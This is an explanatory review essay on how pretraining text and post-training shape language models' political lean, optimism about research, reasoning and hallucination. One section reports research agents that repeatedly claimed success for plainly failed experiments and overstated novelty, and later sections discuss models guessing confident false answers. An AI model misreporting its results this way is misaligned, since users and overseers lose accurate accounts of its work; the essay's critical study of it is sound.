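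Researchers can also show base models how to answer by putting examples in the prompt. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 and OLMo models before and after instruction tuning on seven questions. The tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the direction of the bias on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parents in two Llama models. A single left–right score can hide changes like these.

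The training text itself also leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify a sample of English documents from the training data of three open models:

| Text | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
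| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most documents were not political, but among those that were, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage of training, by the widest margin in post-training. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher. Chatbot output on the web cannot explain the whole imbalance, because The Pile dates from 2020 and has the highest ratio of the pretraining corpora.

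Ceron and colleagues then compared the opinions in the text with the models' own answers on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, and its correlation with its pretraining text was 0.92. Pythia's correlation with The Pile was lower, at 0.66, and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

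These correlations are weaker evidence of a cause than they look. Each is based on only eight issues, and the four corpora of pretraining and midtraining text are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's opinions would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not show that changing the text would change the models' opinions. Feng and colleagues' experiment provides some of that missing evidence, but for older and much smaller models.

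Most likely, the corpus gives base models a mild left lean, and post-training usually makes it stronger and more consistent. How much each contributes probably varies between developers. Researchers could test this more directly by fine-tuning one base model on conversations with no political content, using several seeds. A lean that still appeared would have to come from pretraining. To find out whether the text was responsible, they could then pretrain the same model on a corpus with equal amounts of left- and right-leaning writing, and repeat the fine-tuning.

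## What happens when failures and reasoning are not published?

Scientists publish only some of their experiments, and their papers leave out most of the thinking behind the work. A model trained on these papers might overestimate how often research succeeds. It might also be trained on many answers but few examples of how scientists reached them.

Unpublished experiments are hard to count because they leave no trace in journals. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, got around this by following the studies of a single programme. TESS, which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. It accepts fewer than a quarter of proposals and requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so the unpublished studies were not simply bad ones. The researchers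 traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the authors of those they could not find. An article from Malhotra's business school, Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra* (2014), adds some of the figures on studies that nobody wrote up:

| Result | Share of studies | Never written up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (all or most hypotheses supported) | 41% | 4% | about 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | 12% | about 50% |
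| Null (all or most hypotheses not supported) | 22% | 65% | 20% |

Strong results were three times as likely as null results to be published, and null results made up less than 10% of the published studies. Journals had little to do with this. Researchers published 57% of the null results they wrote up, against 63% of the strong ones, according to the figures in the table. Most of the difference arose earlier, when researchers with null results decided not to write a paper. Of 26 who explained why, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication and nine had turned to other work. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples than in their unpublished studies.

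Registered reports avoid much of this problem because journals decide whether to publish a study based on its question and method, before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Selective publication is a likely cause of much of the difference, though some of it may come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier ideas.

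Machine learning research also tends to publish successes more than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the authors said their method beat the standard ones, and 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak baseline.

### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure of how far a literature overstates success. The null result gap is

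Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates),

where both probabilities refer to hypotheses in published work. Chauhan's example from psychology is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project in which researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and about 36% of the results held up. The 0.92 is an assumption about how often psychology papers present their hypotheses as successful. With Scheel and colleagues' 96% instead, the gap would be 0.60. Chauhan's rough estimates for other fields are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

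The measure compares what published papers report with what replicates. Despite its name, it does not count missing null results, and it is also affected by small samples, flexible analysis and problems in the replications themselves. Suppose papers report success for 92 of 100 hypotheses, but only 36 of the 100 are true. If researchers then published 100 null results about other, false hypotheses, the gap would halve from 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56 to 0.46 − 0.18 = 0.28, although nobody would have corrected a single false claim. To find out whether a particular effect is real, a reader needs the null results about that effect.

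Chauhan also argues that AI systems for research can make the distortion worse. These systems search for papers, summarise them and score the resulting ideas, and each step may favour positive findings. Chauhan assigns the steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and multiplies them to reach the claim that a typical system amplifies the distortion 2.18-fold.

All three multipliers are assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. Chauhan chose them with related findings in mind, such as Franco and colleagues' 40-point difference in publication rates, but did not measure them in any AI system. Smaller values give a product of 1.52 or 1.33. The product can never be less than 1, because the definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the formula assumes the amplification it is meant to show. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two probabilities cannot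 exceed 1. Chauhan therefore treats the result as an index and relies more on the general argument that small biases in the same direction add up.

For years psychologists published studies of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. A large replication in many laboratories later found little support for it. An AI system asked for ways to improve self-control may still base its proposals on the older papers, because there are many of them and their findings agree. This could happen even if the model had learned nothing false in training, since a literature search alone can return a one-sided set of papers.

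### Do models expect research to succeed?

Publication bias does not necessarily make a model optimistic about research. A model that writes the end of an abstract should usually report a success, because abstracts usually do. But when asked directly how often research fails, it can draw on other text. For example, Lee cites a published paper's figure that more than 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval. Sentences like this could teach a model how often research fails, just as "most bananas are yellow" may teach it the usual color of bananas.

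Lee argues that models inherit the optimism of the literature and proposes two experiments to test this, but acknowledges having run neither. In the first, a researcher would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, give a model only what was known at the start of each trial, and compare its predicted chances of success with the outcomes. In the second, the model would also see records of related trials, with either successes, failures or both included.

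Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, ran a related test on research proposals. They started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness. They selected papers on which the reviewers agreed, and used a model to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. This gave 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. The researchers also tried a strict prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. These are the averages:

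| Prompt | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 points |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 points |

Ho and colleagues call the 74% an optimism bias. The last column suggests the more basic problem is that the models were poor at telling weak proposals from sound ones under either prompt. The strict prompt made them reject more of both. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve under the standard prompt, approving 35% of the weak proposals and 75% of the sound ones, but it rejected every proposal under the strict prompt. A model with a stable estimate of how often research plans are sound would not change its answers so much.

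The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so some weak proposals may have seemed sound without the results. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same information the models had. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. They missed the subtler faults that reviewers had found, but they did detect a glaring mismatch. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

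Access to the literature helped only a little. ScholarEval, a system that looks up earlier work before scoring an idea, approved nearly all proposals at most of the thresholds tested. At the strictest threshold, it still approved about two-thirds of the weak proposals.

The test also compared a base model with its post-trained version, both from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Under the standard prompt, the base model approved 81.0% of the weak proposals and the post-trained model approved 80.8%, so post-training does not seem to have created the leniency in this model. Published text remains a possible cause, but the base model followed the instructions well enough for the researchers to score it, so its pretraining may have included assistant-style examples. ICLR also publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so the web contains detailed criticism of weak machine learning research.

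### A benchmark for optimism, and a problem with it

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism about everyday matters such as exams, businesses and health. For each of 60 scenarios they asked a model for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. They call the mismatch between the answers the skew:

skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)),

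with both probabilities in per cent. If a model gives someone a 70% chance of passing an exam and a 40% chance of not passing, the skew is 70 − 60 = 10. Fourteen of 16 models had a positive skew, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative one.

They also compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Some of the results were:

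| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |

These results are weaker evidence about optimism than the benchmark's name suggests. The formula is the same as P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the good and bad outcomes doesn't change the score. A model that gave every good outcome 80% and every bad one 20% would have a skew of zero, even if those forecasts were very optimistic. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which produces a skew of −15 and counts as pessimism.

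A positive skew means that the two answers add up to more than 100%, which would happen if a model gave too much probability to whatever outcome the question mentioned. Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown for GPT-5.4 mini fits this explanation. The model's skew was +13.1, but on average it gave good outcomes a probability of about 57% and bad ones about 56%.

The comparison of base and post-trained models still shows that post-training can shift a model's probability judgements a long way, in a direction that depends on the developer. Some base models had a positive skew and others a negative one, although all were trained largely on web text. The scores for the two largest Llama base models are less certain because about 40% of their answers were unusable.

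In biology, recent models have erred in the opposite direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models hypotheses such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this type of cell", along with results from related experiments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but the probabilities they gave were too low. Their forecasts were no better overall than answering 50% every time.

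Part of this underconfidence comes from the design of the test. The researchers selected the hypotheses so that half were true, but in the original data one outcome was far more common than the other. A model that predicts that most drugs don't affect most genes could be right about biology and still score badly on this test. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate. Even so, a model that had simply learned the success rate of published papers should have overestimated the probabilities.

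### Published successes or rewards for pleasing people?

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw overoptimism in models doing research. They used six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to develop ideas and plan machine learning experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Code to run the experiments and write the papers. Three of the four projects failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted at a conference for research by AI systems.

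The models repeatedly reported success when an experiment had plainly failed, and in their drafts called ordinary work "the first ever paper" on its subject. Trehan and Chopra believe this probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. They did not test this idea, and they also describe a simpler cause. The agents that judged the results often read other agents' summaries instead of the raw output, so a mistaken claim of success could pass from one agent to the next.

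If a model's optimism comes from published successes, it should already be present in the base model and be greatest in fields where null results most often go unpublished. If it comes from rewards, it should appear or grow during post-training and extend to matters unrelated to science.

So far the evidence does not clearly favour either cause. The Qwen3.5 comparison counts against rewards as the only cause of lenient judgements, but it covers a single model. The biology results count against a general expectation that hypotheses succeed. Both causes may also contribute to the same project. A model that calls its own paper groundbreaking could be imitating the abstracts it learned from, since authors often stress how new their work is. When a model tells a user that a broken program works, a reward for pleasing people is a more natural explanation than the influence of journals.

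Lee's clinical trial experiment could separate the causes if researchers ran it on base models as well as post-trained ones. Lee also suggests measuring publication bias in several areas of medicine and checking whether models overestimate success most where the bias is greatest. Rewards for agreeableness would not obviously produce that pattern.

### Training on failed reactions

If missing failures are a problem, adding them to the training data should help. Lee cites a chemistry experiment as early evidence that it does. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used a language model that takes the starting chemicals of a reaction as a line of text and writes out the product. The model had learned from about 396,000 reactions in US patents, nearly all successful.

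Their main test used reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring of carbon atoms. The difficulty is predicting where on the ring the atom will attach. The researchers created 748 failed reactions themselves by moving the atom to a wrong position. They combined these with either 220 successful reactions or only 22, to imitate a field in which successes are rare.

They compared two ways of training. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the successful reactions. For reinforcement learning, they first trained a separate classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones, and its scores for the language model's predictions served as the reward signal. The table shows how often each model predicted the right product for successful reactions it had not seen:

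| Successful reactions in training | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve on the original model, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, or about six more correct answers on a test set of 164 reactions. The results are averages over five ways of dividing the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.8 points. With 220 successes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

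Successes were therefore far more useful than failures. The 198 extra successes improved fine-tuning by 13.6 points, almost four times the gain from reinforcement learning with 748 failures. This makes sense because a success shows where the atom goes, while a failure rules out only one position.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the gain came from the failures, because the two methods differ in more than their data. A fairer test would use reinforcement learning in both cases and leave the failures out of one. Because the researchers could generate these failures from the successes, the result does not show what chemists would gain by publishing the failures in their notebooks.

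A second dataset came closer to that. It contained real laboratory results from robots and chemists who tried many combinations of catalysts and conditions. Toniato and colleagues counted a reaction as failed if it yielded 1% or less of the product. When successes were scarce, the right product was among the model's top ten answers in 44.1% of test cases after reinforcement learning and 42.7% after fine-tuning alone. The reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so the better model had also had more training.

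Real failures can be hard to interpret because a reaction may produce nothing for reasons that have little to do with the chemistry, such as a contaminated flask. Lee suggests labelling published failures as flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative result, or cases where nobody can tell which. Without these labels, one badly run test might lead a model trained on the failures to predict that a good idea will not work.

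### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Published accounts of successful work also leave out much of its history. Writers skip steps that an expert can fill in, as Grice's maxim predicts, and they cut the ideas that failed because readers want the result. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked with GPT-5 Pro in 2025 and found it too confident in existing methods. This did not surprise them, because mathematicians seldom write down why the obvious approach to a problem fails.

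Missing steps make text harder to learn from. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, give the example of a solution in which the answer, 890, depends on several steps of algebra. One well-known competition problem with that answer asks for the largest whole number n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. Since

n³ + 100 = (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100) − 900,

n + 10 must divide 900, so the largest possible n is 890. If the training text contains only the question and the answer, the model has to predict "890" in one go. A model that could only guess among the numbers up to 1,000 would have a loss of about 10 bits on that answer. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to memorise 890, which is no help with the next problem. If the text includes the algebra, each step follows fairly easily from the one before, and the model can learn a method.

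Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe published text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. If X is the text and Z the thoughts behind it, the probability of both together is

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z).

Ordinary pretraining uses only X, because nobody recorded Z. Ruan and colleagues had another model guess Z and then trained on both.

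"Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts" (Ruan et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model with 1.1 billion parameters was further pretrained on mathematical web pages. Before each passage, the researchers inserted background knowledge and reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written to explain it. The model scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages. Another model, trained on pages that GPT-4o mini had reworded in a step-by-step style, scored 19.4%. Rewording the pages therefore produced about 14 of the 20 points gained, without any attempt to recover the writer's thoughts. Some of that improvement probably came from clearer text, and some from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge of mathematics.

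Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write the thoughts itself, to reduce the dependence on a stronger model. After a little initial training on examples, it wrote several candidate thoughts for each passage, and an algorithm selected among them by how well they accounted for the text. The model then trained on the selected thoughts and repeated the process. Its results improved over at least three rounds and were better than those of models trained on the original pages. A stronger model's knowledge cannot explain the later gains.

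### Longer thoughts and corrected mistakes

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler method on a larger scale. They asked an open model to write out an expert's thinking about each document and added it to the end. Then they trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One trained on ordinary documents and the other on documents with thoughts. These are the percentages of correct answers:

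| Test | Ordinary documents | Documents with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 19.2 | 50.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.1 | 21.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 66.5 | 75.0 |

The thoughts took up so much of the second model's training text that it trained on only about a third as many documents as the first. In another experiment, both models trained for 40 billion tokens, using the same 10 billion tokens of documents. The ordinary model went through the documents four times and its scores levelled off or rose slowly, while the model with thoughts kept improving.

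These gains are large, but the study did not test reworded documents for comparison, so it is unclear how much the gains depend on reasoning. The thoughts came after the document, so they could not help the model predict an answer where it first appeared. They probably helped by repeating the answer with the steps included.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with existing models provide better evidence that missing reasoning mattered. They gave Llama and Qwen models extra training on documents with thoughts, fine-tuned them on worked solutions, and compared them with models that had only the fine-tuning. The extra training raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 59.8% to 75.5% on 500 competition problems, but raised the score of a Qwen model half that size only from 79.6% to 82.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama gained more because its original training text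 contained less reasoning. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because the Qwen model also had less room to improve.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model inserts thoughts between the sentences of documents during midtraining, so each thought can help with the text that follows. The model leaves the original words unchanged.

All of these thoughts differ from the ones the writer had. The model that produces them has already seen the finished text, so it can explain how to get from the question to the right answer without going wrong. A mathematician may have spent a week on an approach that failed, and a model could not reconstruct that week from the published proof.

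Ye (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether including mistakes in training text improves a model's reasoning. A program generated school-style math problems with solutions. Some of the solutions contained a wrong step followed immediately by its correction. Models pretrained on these solutions reasoned more accurately than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. They did this in a single answer, without a further prompt to check their work.

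Training on wrong steps and their corrections likely helped in part because error-free text contains no examples of what to do after an error. A model trained only on error-free text has always seen each step build on the last, so it will tend to build on its own mistakes. It can learn to correct them from text that includes corrections. The problems were artificial, and the program that generated them could identify exactly which steps were wrong. Adding realistic mistakes to a history essay or a biology paper would be much harder.

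### Letting a model produce its own reasoning

Reinforcement learning is another way to supply what writers leave out. When an automatic check rewards correct final answers, the reasoning that led to them also becomes more likely, even if nobody has written it down. The model's attempts also include false starts, and if going back to fix an error leads to more right answers, training reinforces that too.

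The two approaches give a model practice at different tasks. A model that adds thoughts to a document explains an answer it can see, which Wang and colleagues point out is often easier than finding one. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the answer itself, as it will when somebody uses it. But if it never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reward, so it needs some ability to reason before it starts, which pretraining on text with worked reasoning can provide. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their two 8-billion-parameter models on the same worked solutions. The one trained on ordinary documents then solved 1% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the one trained on documents with added thoughts solved 35%.

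Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs answers that a program can check, which is why it has worked best in mathematics and programming. Researchers can add inferred thoughts to any document, including a legal judgment or a historical argument. Some have combined the approaches by rewarding a model during pretraining for reasoning that helps it predict the next token. Wang and colleagues note that this takes far more computing power, because the model has to generate new reasoning throughout training. Thoughts added to documents need to be written only once.

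Neither Ruan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning given equal resources, and the approaches are hard to separate. The model that wrote the thoughts used by Wang and colleagues was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, which developed much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning. Part of what their models gained from better text therefore came originally from reinforcement learning.

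## Why do models guess when they do not know?

People also leave little record of what they don't know. In conversation, someone who is asked a question usually has to say something, even if it is only "I don't know". On a web forum, thousands of people may read a question, and those who can't answer it move on without posting.

Suppose 1,000 people read a question online and ten of them know the answer. If five of those ten reply, and one of the other 990 posts that they don't know, the page has five answers and one admission of ignorance, although 99% of its readers did not know the answer. A model trained on many such pages learns to follow questions with answers. When someone asks it about something it has not learned, the most likely continuation is still an answer. This is the textual explanation of hallucination, the usual term for plausible falsehoods that a model makes up.

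Filters may add to the imbalance. C4's rule against very short pages, for example, probably removes many questions that nobody answered.

No one seems to have measured any of this directly. Researchers could sample questions from a corpus and count how many received an answer, an admission of ignorance or no reply. Until someone does, the explanation rests on a reasonable guess about how people behave.

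The closest evidence comes from Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early 20th century, and gave it no post-training. They then tested it on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, and 92 real ones with an invented detail. In one event from the last group, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and presents the art of flying, which is the invented detail.

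The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses between at each step, averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. Its probabilities therefore contained a signal of unfamiliarity, but its writing did not reflect this. Phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared at a rate of 3.5% for unfamiliar kinds of question and 8.3% for familiar ones.

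Chen and colleagues attribute this to the manners of the imperial court. Officials in Classical Chinese texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers counted phrases in the models' output and not in the corpora. The gap between 3.5% and 8.3% is also tentative, because it comes from seven stages of a single training run. But none of the eight small models they tested, in Chinese, English and Japanese, expressed uncertainty when it should have.

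If they are right, adding more admissions of ignorance to a corpus might not help much. Writers say "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, but the gaps in a model's knowledge are different from theirs. Learning to predict when writers will admit ignorance therefore doesn't teach a model about its own gaps.

### Why a model that fits its text makes errors

Kalai and colleagues offer a competing account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a base model would make things up even if every sentence in its corpus were true. They start with judging whether a statement is valid, a task that looks easier than writing. In their "Is-It-Valid" test, half the statements are true and come from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn at random from all the plausible false ones.

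Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The result that connects the test to writing is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the text.

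The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. Suppose the model wrongly counts a tenth of the false statements as valid. Each of those statements has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must write one of them at least 10% of the time.

Now suppose it wrongly rejects a tenth of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur. These rejected statements lie below the threshold, and a calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as the text does, here 10%. The true statements among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, which is very small if there are far more ways to be wrong than right. False statements get the rest. Adding the two failures gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up half the test.

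A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability could lower its loss by rescaling that probability.

### Birthdays

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

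Birthdays are a good test case because nothing else about a person reveals the date, and there are 364 wrong answers for each person. A corpus may mention Einstein's birthday thousands of times and someone else's only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least about the singleton rate, the share of examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the corpus.

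The argument uses a method from Alan Turing for estimating what a sample has missed. If a biologist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 20%. Now suppose a corpus contains ten million mentions of birthdays, and two million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About a fifth of further mentions would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model writes about such people as often as they would appear in further text, and almost every date it gives for them is wrong.

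The exact bound is slightly lower than the singleton rate. For N examples it is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 15.3% of the time given ten million examples and at least 18.9% given a billion. The researchers also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm that errs at most 20.4% of the time with ten million examples, so the bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

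This result applies even if the corpus contains "I don't know". Suppose the same corpus also had ten million exchanges in which someone asks for a birthday and nobody knows it, spread evenly over famous and obscure people. The two million single mentions would now be a tenth of the examples, so the bound would fall to about 10%. But the model would give a date only half the time, and about a fifth of those dates would still be wrong. The extra text would make the model answer less often but no more reliably. Its answers would become more reliable only if the admissions of ignorance were concentrated on the people whose birthdays it had not learned.

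The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of "I don't know" in the corpus makes models guess more often, but the prediction objective would produce some guesses even without that shortage.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could correct this, since an assistant no longer has to match the proportions of its corpus. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that picks a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, and a model that declines scores none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers, and its scoring guide may still favour an answer with made-up details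 over one that admits ignorance.

They propose to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A target of 50% makes the penalty one point, and a target of 90% makes it nine. The researchers want these penalties in the main tests, including SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software. A separate test for hallucination would carry little weight if all the others still rewarded guessing.

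The mathematics of the scoring is sound, but no experiment backs the claim that the scoring makes models guess. A test affects a model only if developers train or select models to do well on it. Post-training can also encourage guessing more directly, by rewarding only right answers or by training on people's preferences. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that the preference data used in post-training was biased against hedged answers.

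In this account, models guess partly because of the text they are trained on and partly because of how they are trained. The text matters because it mentions some facts only once and contains falsehoods that a base model may repeat. The prediction objective pushes the model to supply a date even for an unfamiliar person. Evaluation has its effect later, by influencing developers' decisions about post-training. The randomness of birthdays is a separate factor that no corpus or training method can change.

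### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for base models. A system that answered questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but reinforcement learning had already made GPT-4 less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

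The reply is correct, though a database with a calculator is a poor substitute for a chatbot. The paper cites other theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Models can avoid hallucination completely, but perhaps only by giving up many correct answers.

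A second objection is that models can now search the web, so what they remember matters less. The researchers accept that search reduces errors. But when a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

Search also does little to fix errors that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The task was difficult because models receive text as tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found the one D.

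The theorem about single mentions also depends on facts being random and unrelated to each other, which most facts are not. For example, a model can often correctly infer a person's native language from their name and place of birth, without having read it anywhere. The singleton rate is therefore a good guide to errors about birthdays and the titles of obscure dissertations, but a poor guide to errors about facts that a model can infer.

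### What the AA-Omniscience results imply

AA-Omniscience, a widely used test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025. The company argued that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding new features, an attempt that might fail can be useful. This argument is a reason for caution about adding penalties to the coding test SWE-bench.

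The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". This takes the questions that a model did not get right and gives the share on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none. These are some of the rates from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

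| Model | Effort setting | Month (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |

The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing. A model that confidently repeats a falsehood it has learned is mistaken, but it isn't guessing. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because the ones a more knowledgeable model can't answer are harder. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a range from 4% to 59%.

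If these models share much of their web text, the lack of "I don't know" in that text cannot explain the range in how often they guess either, because it should push all of them towards guessing. Most of the difference would then have to come from what each developer did, probably in post-training. This is an inference, because the developers keep their training data private. Their models may also differ in licensed text, synthetic documents and midtraining, any of which could affect how often a model guesses.

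Changes between models from the same company support the inference. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the new model's rate was 38 points lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro, released a few months earlier. The way people post on the web cannot have changed that much between one model and the next.

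The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Developers compete on largely the same tests, so a shared incentive to guess cannot explain why some developers' models guess more than others. It could still explain why guessing is common, and so could the text the models are trained on.

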